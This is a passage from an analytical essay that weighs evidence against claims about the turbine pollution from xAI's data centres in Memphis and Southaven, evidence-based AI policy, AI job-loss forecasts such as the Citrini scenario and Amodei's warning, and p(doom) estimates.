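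The satellite comparison is weaker than it looks. The model predicted a 1% change in particles, which is very small for any satellite estimate to detect, and the comparison would probably have come out the same way if the true change was 3%. Nitrogen dioxide would have been a better pollutant to measure, because turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than particles. The starting date may also blur the result. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, xAI began installing turbines soon after it announced the project in June 2024, so any that ran that summer would fall in the "before" period.

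### Two days in June

The city's laboratory samples came from equipment that a contractor put out for 10 to 13 hours on 13 and 16 June 2025 at three places: a church in Boxtown, a site in Whitehaven and City Hall downtown. The contractor tested for ten pollutants, including nitrogen dioxide, formaldehyde and particles. Young said that the first results had found "no dangerous levels" of pollution at any of the three places, according to the Memphis Flyer, and the city called the results "definitive and reassuring". But in the same news release the city also called them "only a snapshot in time", as MLK50 (2025), a Memphis news site, pointed out, and a snapshot can be reassuring but not definitive.

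Wind direction matters most here, and the technicians noted winds from the south or south-southwest for nearly all of the sampling. Those winds carry exhaust north, but the Boxtown church is east-southeast of the turbines. By the evening of 13 June the wind had turned westerly, which would have sent exhaust towards Boxtown for part of that day. On 16 June it stayed southerly. Boxtown may therefore have been in the plume's path for a few hours or less over the two days, which is close to the invented example.

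The laboratory also could not report particle concentrations below 31 to 42 micrograms per cubic metre, depending on the sample, and all six samples were below that. The EPA's annual standard for fine particles is 9 micrograms, so a concentration more than three times the standard would still have been "too low to detect", the city's phrase for many of its results. Nitrogen dioxide was below the laboratory's limit, roughly 20 parts per billion averaged over the day, in every sample. That is good evidence against a constant high level at the three sites, but the tests would have missed a short peak, because a single hour at 100 parts per billion, the federal one-hour limit, adds only about 8 to a 12-hour average.

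These limits also affect the check that Batbaatar and colleagues made. They acknowledged that they couldn't compare results for benzene and several other chemicals because the laboratory's methods couldn't detect traces of them. But the particle and nitrogen dioxide results were also non-detections. Readings below the detection limit are consistent with a prediction of almost nothing, but they would also be consistent with a prediction many times higher.

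*Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* reported that SELC's main complaint was that the city hadn't tested for ozone. Ozone levels in Memphis regularly exceed the national standard. But ozone forms over hours in sunlight, and fresh exhaust destroys some of it near the stack, so two days of ozone readings in Boxtown would have revealed little about xAI either. The stronger criticisms concern the short testing period, the wind direction, and the placement of the equipment, some of which was under a staircase and against a wall.

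### One satellite analysis, two numbers

TIME asked Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to analyse satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide. They used public data from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every daylight hour, and from a European satellite. After adjusting for the weather, they found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis was 3% higher after June 2024 than before. Peak levels were 79% higher immediately around the data centre and 9% higher in Boxtown.

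A supporter of xAI could cite only the 3% as proof that the effect is trivial, and a campaigner could cite only the 79% to argue the opposite. SELC's timeline gives only the 3%, though it says that the pollutant "jumped". Fu and Sun preferred the peaks because short spells of high pollution are worse for the lungs. That is a good medical reason, but peaks are statistically less reliable. The 79% compares the highest hourly values, so one unusual afternoon can change it, and a longer record tends to have a higher maximum by chance alone. TIME published no margin of error for either figure. The two researchers also said that the changes probably reflected both xAI and the nearby Allen power plant, which had been running more. Their analysis makes it more likely that the turbines had some effect, but it doesn't establish how large that effect was.

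Residents eventually put up monitors themselves. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) describes PurpleAir sensors that recorded fine particles at three sites from November 2025 to March 2026. Average concentrations exceeded the EPA's annual standard at every hour of the day, and topped 15 micrograms per cubic metre in the Westwood and Whitehaven area. The county health department replied that the data "cannot be compared to EPA standards" because the EPA hasn't approved the sensors for regulation. That is true, and the data also cover only four winter months rather than a full year. However, the researchers had spent a month checking the sensors beside approved monitors, following the EPA's guidelines. A better objection is that the project can't show how much pollution xAI added, since the sensors went up after the turbines and can't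 distinguish between sources of particles.

The department's reply would also have been more convincing if it had had its own data. South Memphis had gone more than a decade without a government air monitor, so in 2025 "no evidence of harm" mostly meant that nobody had looked in a way that would have found any. Nobody had shown dangerous levels of nitrogen dioxide in Boxtown either, and it is now too late to measure what the levels were then. SELC says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025. The county approved a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July.

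The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce, which had helped to recruit xAI and counted it as its biggest investor, told TIME there was no evidence that xAI was doing anything law or policy did not allow. This addressed permits, but not residents' questions about the effects on their lungs.

### Across the state line

xAI's next data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its power comes from turbines a mile or so away in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator decided in July 2025 that portable turbines could run there for up to a year without air permits. The company, which SpaceX has since acquired and renamed SpaceXAI, acknowledged 27 turbines in January 2026. State officials counted 69 by July, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

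Qiang and colleagues took TEMPO's measurements of nitrogen dioxide in the column of air above the Southaven site and subtracted the level in a comparison area 10 to 20 kilometres away. They compared each hour in 2026 with the same hour and date in 2024 and 2025. From April to July, the excess near the turbines rose by about half of the earlier average. No other place among 656 urban locations in the United States had a rise that stood out so far from its own history in any year since 2020.

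A rise alone wouldn't identify the source, so they tested other explanations. Construction is an unlikely cause because there was no significant change between 2024 and 2025, even after it began. The rise grew as the company added turbines. It extended downwind and was strongest in light winds, as pollution from a nearby source should be. Two power stations in the area would have had to emit about 75 times what they reported to produce the rise.

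A rough calculation, again with an invented input, shows how strong this evidence is. If the turbines had no effect and every city was equally likely to come first, Southaven's chance would have been 1 in 656. Suppose that with a real effect its chance was one in two. The likelihood ratio is then 328, and someone who had thought a real effect 10% likely should now think it about 97% likely. By comparison, the two clean days in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.81.

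About 116,000 people, most of them Black, live in the area of raised nitrogen dioxide, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. The nearest recently active regulatory monitor is about 25 kilometres away. Taylor Logsdon, a Southaven resident, recorded fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time with her own monitors, but they couldn't identify the source.

It is harder to establish how much the turbines emit than whether they have raised nitrogen dioxide. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) inferred emissions from the shape of the plume in TEMPO's images and the wind speed. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions from a list of the turbines, each model's emission rate and the hours each turbine ran. The table compares both estimates with the permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site and the NAACP's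 claims in its lawsuit, all converted to kilograms an hour.

| Estimate | Method | Nitrogen oxides, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for 41 permanent turbines | Legal limit | 47 |
| NAACP complaint, at least 27 turbines | Potential, about 1,700 US tons a year | about 176 |
| Qiang and colleagues, April to July 2026 | Turbine list, emission rates, running time | 216 |
| Qiang and colleagues, mid-July to September 2026 | Gas deliveries and stack tests | 181 to 309 |
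| NAACP, later figure | Potential, over 5,000 US tons a year | over 518 |
| Gauld and colleagues, after February 2026 | Satellite images of the plume | 870 ± 165 |

The two research teams' estimates differ by a factor of four over largely the same months. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their initial estimate of 489 kilograms by 1.78 because their method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power plants with monitors in their stacks. That correction may not hold in a city. Even without it, their estimate is more than double the other team's, and with it the estimate exceeds what the NAACP's lawyers say the plant has the potential to emit. Qiang and colleagues took their emission rates from manufacturers' models and tests elsewhere, so their estimate would not account for a turbine that ran dirtier than its specification. Hourly readings from the stacks would resolve the disagreement,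 but the company publishes none.

Gauld and colleagues also wrote that emissions were about 19 times higher than the permit would suggest. SpaceXAI could fairly object that the permit covers the permanent turbines, while Gauld and colleagues measured the temporary ones. Their method also couldn't detect emissions at the permitted level, and Qiang and colleagues put their own detection threshold at about 100 kilograms an hour. This is awkward for regulators, because the permanent plant could emit twice its limit without being detected from space.

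The estimate of deaths comes entirely from modelling. Qiang and colleagues fed their 216 kilograms into an air-quality model and multiplied the exposure to fine particles by the death rates that earlier studies had linked to it. They got about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or 8.5 using a newer study of American adults. If Gauld's team is right about emissions and deaths rise in proportion, the 4.4 becomes about 18. These estimates exclude ozone and childhood asthma. They can't be checked against death registers, because the model puts half of the deaths more than 150 kilometres from the site, among millions of people who die of the same diseases for other reasons. Someone could therefore truthfully say for decades that nobody had observed a death from the turbines.

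One finding in the same study favours the company. In the main model, the fleet and the regional grid do about the same total damage to health per unit of electricity. The fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's, but the totals are about level once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because some of the grid's power comes from coal.

### Answers in court

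The NAACP sued in April 2026, and the legal question is whether the turbines needed permits. Southaven alderman William Jerome told Scientific American, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected the company's argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet ruled on a request to shut the turbines down during the case. The state regulator replied that it was not a party and that the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

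The US Justice Department instead tried to have the suit dismissed, and failed on 19 October. In a statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, it warned that "overly burdensome regulation" could threaten national security, and said that permitting was Mississippi's job. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The national-security claims are about the effects of stopping the turbines, so they could be right even if every estimate of pollution were too low. To weigh those effects against the harm from pollution, a court or a voter needs an estimate of that harm.

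*Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November, after a two-day hearing, the state permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines.

### Laws against harms that have not happened

Unlike the air in Boxtown, which someone could have monitored at any time, a catastrophe that hasn't occurred can't be measured, and opponents of California's SB 1047 used this as an argument in 2024. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Lofgren objected to "addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination and deepfakes.

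Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the bill dealt with engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of mass destruction as a potential danger of their models. He also gave a good answer to the charge of neglect by listing nine other bills before the legislature that session, on deepfakes, discrimination and related harms. His case for the catastrophic risks rested on developers' warnings and experts' opinions, so Lofgren was right that nobody had observed the harm.

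A legislator who writes a rule for an unobserved harm has no casualty figures for checking whether the rule works or covers the right companies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that estimating the probability of such harms is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote the fullest reply, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object that a high standard of proof favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and that companies hold much of the evidence. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth launch. For illustration, a shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine safe flights about 69% of the time,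 and one with a 0.1% chance about 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so nine successes barely distinguish a dangerous shuttle from a safe one. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe are no stronger evidence against a risk of a few per cent a year.

Casper and colleagues base their historical argument on tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three quotations with the subject blanked out and invite the reader to guess who was speaking. In the first, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." In the second, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and her colleagues. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret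 his part in the industry's campaign and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is real but proves less than it seems to. Companies facing regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not their product is dangerous, so the request barely helps to distinguish dangerous products from safe ones. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous because the warnings came true, while an industry that called for patience over a risk that turned out to be small is forgotten. The timing differs too. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking Congress to ignore existing evidence, whereas Lofgren was describing a real gap in the evidence. The guessing game also shortens its quotations, and the blanks and ellipses hide which precaution the 2024 letter was discussing.

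Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. They write that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence. Lofgren's argument is much weaker against a duty to report than against a ban.

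Memphis fits this better than any of their own examples. A requirement to measure the exhaust would not have stopped any turbines, but without that requirement, a professor had to rely on the company's application, the city had to improvise two days of sampling, and satellites detected the plume in Southaven only after the fleet had grown large.

Casper and colleagues too quickly dismiss the obvious objection to reporting rules, which is cost. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI, which assumes that those dangers are large. Their better point is that leading developers had already promised to do most of what the rules would require. To the worry that reports will lead to stricter rules later, they reply that this would happen only because the information persuaded people. They don't discuss the problem that a reporting rule produces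 only the information it requires. Memphis tested for ten pollutants and got reassuring results for all of them, but ozone was not among the ten.

Acting on a wrong model can do harm in either direction. Jia's first model gave a city reassuring results based on 15 turbines when it had 35. A model that exaggerates can make people pay for protection they don't need. At Southaven, the case for fitting SCR to the temporary turbines depends on the emissions estimate. Qiang and colleagues calculated that SCR on a new turbine prevents health damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only about a third of its cost over a two-year stay at one site. A regulator that looks only at the temporary stay would reasonably decide against it. But if emissions are four times higher, as Gauld and colleagues estimated, and the benefits rise in proportion, the benefits would exceed the cost within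 the two years. Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant requires continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, but the letter and orders under which the temporary turbines run do not.

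## Job loss: forecasts against employment figures

The US government counts jobs every month, and private firms publish figures on payrolls, job adverts and announced layoffs. But the most serious warnings about AI and work concern 2027 to 2030, and most people who rebut them cite the latest figures.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 investors began passing around CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a memo with the fictional date of 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies' shares has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. CitriniResearch called the piece a thought exercise and "a scenario, not a prediction". The crash comes about in five steps:

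1. In late 2025, AI coding tools become good enough for companies to build software that they used to rent. Software suppliers lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other firms with many office workers do the same. Profits rise at first, and so do share prices.
3. People who lose well-paid jobs take worse ones, which pushes down pay there too, and they spend less. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%.
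4. Firms with fewer customers protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, which starts the cycle again.
5. Loans to software companies go bad in 2027, life insurers that hold the loans take losses, and by mid-2028 lenders doubt the mortgages of people with excellent credit.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, fell more than 1% on the Monday after CitriniResearch's memo appeared and recovered on Tuesday. Niquette and Shirley (2026), reporting for Bloomberg, attributed the fall to the memo. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told them that the memo was "an interesting piece of science fiction". This did little to rebut it, since CitriniResearch had already said that the events were imaginary. He also objected that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", a claim that readers can check.

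### Can output rise while spending falls?

Statisticians can measure a country's output by adding up what people spend on it:

output (GDP) = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Measured output equals total spending by definition, because statisticians count unsold goods as the producer's investment in inventory. So Yared is right that measured output can't rise while total spending falls.

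Consumer spending can fall while output rises, however, if another component of GDP grows enough. Suppose output starts at 100 and consumption at 70, roughly its share of the US economy. If output rises to 103 and consumption drops by 5%, to 66.5, everything else has to grow by about 22%, from 30 to 36.5. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm that published its own rebuttal, put AI capital spending at 2% of GDP, so that spending would have to more than quadruple if nothing else grew.

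Whether consumption would fall depends on who receives the income. In the memo, workers' share of GDP drops from 56% in 2024 to 46%. If total output grew by 10% over the same period, from 100 to 110, wages would fall from 56 to 50.6, and all other income, mostly profits, would rise from 44 to 59.4. If workers spent 90 cents of each dollar they earned, consumption would fall only if business owners spent less than about 32 cents of each extra dollar they received. The memo's assumption is possible because rich people save more than others, but it does not follow from accounting alone.

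If the owners neither spend nor invest the extra money, and the government doesn't step in, firms can't sell what they could produce. They cut production, and output and spending fall together, so the identity holds in a slump too. Part of CitriniResearch's story follows this course, with strong growth in 2026 and two consecutive quarters of shrinking real GDP by mid-2027. Productivity, or output per hour, could still rise during that slump if working hours fell faster than output.

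Yared's objection does succeed against the memo's concept of "Ghost GDP", which CitriniResearch defined as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Output in the accounts has either been bought or is in a firm's inventory.

Yared told Bloomberg that AI would either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise. He left out the possibility that total income rises while most people's pay doesn't. Economists call this an "Engels' pause", after a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

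Citadel Securities stated the accounting point more carefully than Yared. It wrote that a lasting contraction would require wages to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. The memo assumes something close to that. In its scenario, Congress is deadlocked and the largest technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. That is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, about the level Citadel Securities gave for AI investment in early 2026. The least believable part of the scenario is that AI replaces millions of office workers while data-centre spending barely grows.

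### Checking the scenario against its own dates

Citadel Securities also noted that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that the share of people using AI at work every day was "unexpectedly stable". These figures are evidence against a collapse that had already begun, but CitriniResearch had placed the sharp fall in postings in November and December 2026, so figures from February couldn't contradict it.

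The firm's argument about computing costs is better because it addresses how the loop works. If companies replaced workers quickly, they would compete for chips and electricity, the price of running AI would rise, and at some point people would be cheaper. How soon depends on how much cheaper AI is at the start. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month, so its price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. At a more realistic starting price, that would happen much sooner.

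By December 2026, most of the events in the memo's opening stage had not happened. CitriniResearch described job openings falling below 5.5 million in October, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reported that about 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on 4 December that openings outnumbered the unemployed by almost a million, according to the transcript in Christopher's *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026* (2026). That works out at about 0.9 unemployed people per opening. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reported that postings on the jobs site Indeed were 7.9% above the previous year's level. The yield on ten-year government bonds was 5.04%, whereas the memo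 described it falling towards 3.2% as investors anticipated weak spending.

A few of the memo's details match the figures. In the memo, pay fails to keep up with prices through 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages grew by 3% over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%. Wages would have outpaced prices if inflation had been at the Federal Reserve's 2% target. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* notes that financial firms have lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. The memo's recession, market crash and 10.2% unemployment rate are all dated to 2027 and 2028.

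### Amodei's forecast and McCrory's measurements

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. He based the estimate on judgement and gave no probability.

The 6.9 million people who are unemployed make up 4.0% of the workforce, so a rate of 10% would mean about 17 million. To reach that by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by roughly 250,000 a month from late 2026. This would be fast, but slower than in the recession of 2007–2009, when the rate doubled from 5% to 10%.

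In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in an essay on X that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. The unemployment rate in June was 4.2%. McCrory also compared workers whose tasks people often automate using Anthropic's model, Claude, with workers in less exposed jobs. He found "no relative deterioration", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*.

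In March, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) scored about 800 occupations using a government database that breaks each one into tasks. A task received credit if a language model could at least double its speed and people were already using Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude did by itself received full credit, and tasks where it assisted a person received half. Each occupation's score weighted its tasks by the time they take. Computer programmers scored 75% and data entry clerks 67%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

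The two researchers then used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, which records the last job of unemployed people. They compared unemployment among the highest-scoring quarter of workers and among those who scored zero, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap between the groups hardly changed.

Anthropic estimates that this method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. One point in a quarter of the workforce is roughly 430,000 people, which would add about a quarter of a point to the national unemployment rate. The method would therefore have clearly detected a white-collar recession on the scale of 2007–2009, but it might have missed the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs.

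The method would also miss some of the harm that CitriniResearch imagined. In the memo, a product manager loses her job at a software company and drives for Uber for a quarter of her old salary, but the survey would count her as employed. The method would also miss graduates who never found a first job in an exposed occupation, because they have no last job to report, and some of them return to study or stop looking.

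### Young workers in exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory found that since ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 had started jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The drop was only just statistically significant, and they found none among older workers.

The largest study of the same question, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. From November 2022 onwards, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below what it would have been had it kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier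 the shortfall was 15%. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, the researchers found no widespread job loss.

They describe these as facts about employment, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's data.

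Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, make the best case for a cause other than AI. Using unemployment insurance claims, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The rise tracked interest rates, and once they included rates in their statistical model, exposure to AI after the launch explained almost nothing more. They also found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier cohorts to enter exposed jobs, a change that also began before ChatGPT.

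But their data on unemployment claims end in October 2025, and new graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it persisted when they controlled for occupations' sensitivity to rates. Most likely, higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom started the decline, and AI may be prolonging it. Data from the next year may be harder to interpret, because investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December 2026.

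If AI does cause mass unemployment, hiring of young people in exposed jobs would probably fall first, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Relative unemployment in exposed occupations would rise next, then new claims for unemployment benefit, and then the national unemployment rate. CitriniResearch expected a further delay before spending fell, because well-paid people can live on savings for two or three quarters. By late 2026, only the indicators for young workers had clearly moved. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that entry-level postings on Indeed were down 7.5% on the year in May 2026, while senior postings rose.

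Ryan Close, who runs the Chicago cocktail machine maker Bartesian, said AI had allowed him to replace senior executives with more junior staff, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

### Layoffs and Hassett's answers

Many warnings about jobs rely on counts of layoffs that companies blame on AI. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 job cuts and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI. For the year to date they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report.

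These figures count planned cuts that employers have announced. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" that month, but Procter & Gamble, which announced cuts in November, plans to make them by 2030. The monthly number of cuts attributed to AI is also volatile, and November's was more than 16 times October's, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Total announced cuts for the year were 41% lower than in 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

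Some cuts attributed to AI may also have had other causes. Critics accuse companies of "AI-washing", which means blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway because of weak sales or past overhiring. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) linked that charge to a Yale Budget Lab report that found no visible disruption. The count can also be too low, since a company that quietly stops hiring graduates announces no cuts. Even if AI caused all 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to it since 2023, they would equal about 0.12% of the workforce.

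Hassett's account of these figures changed between February and May. In February he told CNBC to expect lower job numbers, partly because AI was raising productivity. Asianet Newsable's *Hassett Says There Could Be A Series Of Lower Job Numbers* quotes him as saying that a firm would make its widgets with one fewer person and "then that person has to find a job". On 11 May he told CNBC that there was "no sign in the data that AI is costing anybody their job right now". Later that month he said on Fox Business that AI "is creating jobs right now" and that employers were hiring new graduates "in droves", according to Financial Express' *Kevin Hassett says 'AI is creating jobs' amid over 140,000 tech layoffs* (2026).

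Hassett's statement of 11 May is narrowly defensible, because the Stanford evidence concerns hiring rather than the loss of existing jobs. His phrase on Fox Business, "not a negative employment story at all", goes too far. He supported it with falling unemployment among new graduates, but that could happen even if exposed occupations had stopped hiring them, as long as they found work elsewhere. He also cited internal data in which small businesses that paid for help with AI doubled their revenue. Outsiders can't see those data, and businesses that are already growing fast are more likely to pay for such help.

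In the November jobs report, payrolls fell by 6,000, against forecasts of a gain of about 90,000, while unemployment dropped to 4.0%. Hassett said this is what happens when the job market is "really, really hot". Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics agreed, calling the report "awesomely strong", but Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it shocking. Unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce, which may only mean that people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving. But employers in a very hot market raise pay to compete for workers, and wage growth was the slowest in almost six years. About 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Hassett's reading is therefore probably too optimistic, though none of these figures show that AI is responsible.

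### What a quiet 2026 rules out

Current data affect fast and slow versions of Amodei's forecast very differently. To use invented numbers, a reader in 2025 might have given a 20% chance to a fast version, in which unemployment reaches 10% by the end of 2027, 20% to a slow version, in which it gets there in 2029 or 2030, and 60% to neither. Unemployment of 4.0% in late 2026 might have a probability of 10% if the fast version is true, 80% if the slow one is, and 95% if neither is. Multiplying each initial chance by the matching probability and rescaling the results to total 100%, as with the likelihood ratio, gives about 3% for the fast version, 21% for the slow one and 76% for neither.

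So a year without large job losses should nearly rule out the forecast of fast losses but barely change the probability of slow ones. Someone who thinks slow losses would also have shown clear early signs by now would lower that probability further, but the gap for young workers is the kind of early sign to expect.

McCrory made a forecast only for the near term, writing that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". He conceded that standard economic models allow for a much more drastic outcome if AI begins to automate innovation itself. He and Amodei disagree about 2027, but little in McCrory's essay contradicts a forecast for 2030.

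### "Not yet" and "could"

Reporters often drop the words that distinguish findings about present employment from forecasts. McCrory's finding was about the present, but IBTimes UK's *Sugarcoating the Risk* said in its headline that Amodei's "own chief economist disagrees" with him, although the article itself says the analysis "does not directly refute" the forecast. TechRadar's *There's no sign in the data* turned Hassett's remark into a claim that AI "isn't leading to cuts". Hassett had not ruled out future losses, and *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government was running a task force on them. In October, the summary of *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) described an AI jobs landscape that "has turned out far more positive than forecast", though more than three years of Amodei's window remained.

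Some accounts of these warnings also misstate them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, wrote in a policy brief that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out "half of white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 20%. He had said half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, and unemployment of 10 to 20%. Lichtenberg described CitriniResearch as "forecasting" defaults that it had presented as fiction. Citadel Securities mocked the idea that anyone could infer job destruction "with significant certainty" from a Substack post, but CitriniResearch had written that it was certain some of its scenarios would not happen. The post was easy to misread as a forecast because it told the story in the past tense, with invented Bloomberg headlines and exact figures.

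Amodei used "could", which is accurate but vague, since it fits a 2% chance as well as a 70% one. A forecaster who uses it can claim success if the losses arrive and deny failure if they don't. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) kept the word and the one-to-five-year window.

Amodei softened the forecast in May 2026. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use. As Lichtenberg reported it, Amodei had changed his account of how work adjusts but cited no new employment figures. His argument works only if customers want far more of what the worker produces and AI doesn't take over the last 10%. The second condition may not hold if, as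 Amodei has repeatedly said, AI is advancing faster than any earlier general-purpose technology.

Amodei repeated the warning in June, saying that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. The same month, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) listed the ability to see disruption "as it develops" among the foundations of its policy proposals. Readers can check McCrory's prediction against the unemployment rate in July 2027. Amodei's May and June statements, as Lichtenberg reported them, included no date or number.

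## Estimates of catastrophe, before and after real incidents

Official statistics track job losses every month, but no agency measures the risk of human extinction. People who estimate it have to use other methods, and those who rebut their estimates usually attack the methods.

People in the AI industry call the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific way to determine it, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, calls such figures wild guesses. People who give these estimates often have different events in mind, and others tend to drop the conditions attached to a figure when they repeat it.

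### Where the figures come from

Survey estimates depend on how the question is worded. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, which retold an article from The Guardian, a survey published in September 2026 asked researchers for the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. That would include a world in which everybody lives but AI systems make all the important decisions. Scher summarised the AI Impacts survey's median of about 10% as the chance that AI kills everyone. If that survey used similar wording, its median also covered outcomes in which people survive.

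The time limit on a personal estimate matters as much as the percentage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10 to 20%. The commentator Andrew Doyle adds that Hinton meant within thirty years. At a steady rate, that is 0.35% to 0.74% a year. A 10% chance within ten years is 1.05% a year, which is 1.4 to 3 times as high, even though 10% is the bottom of Hinton's range.

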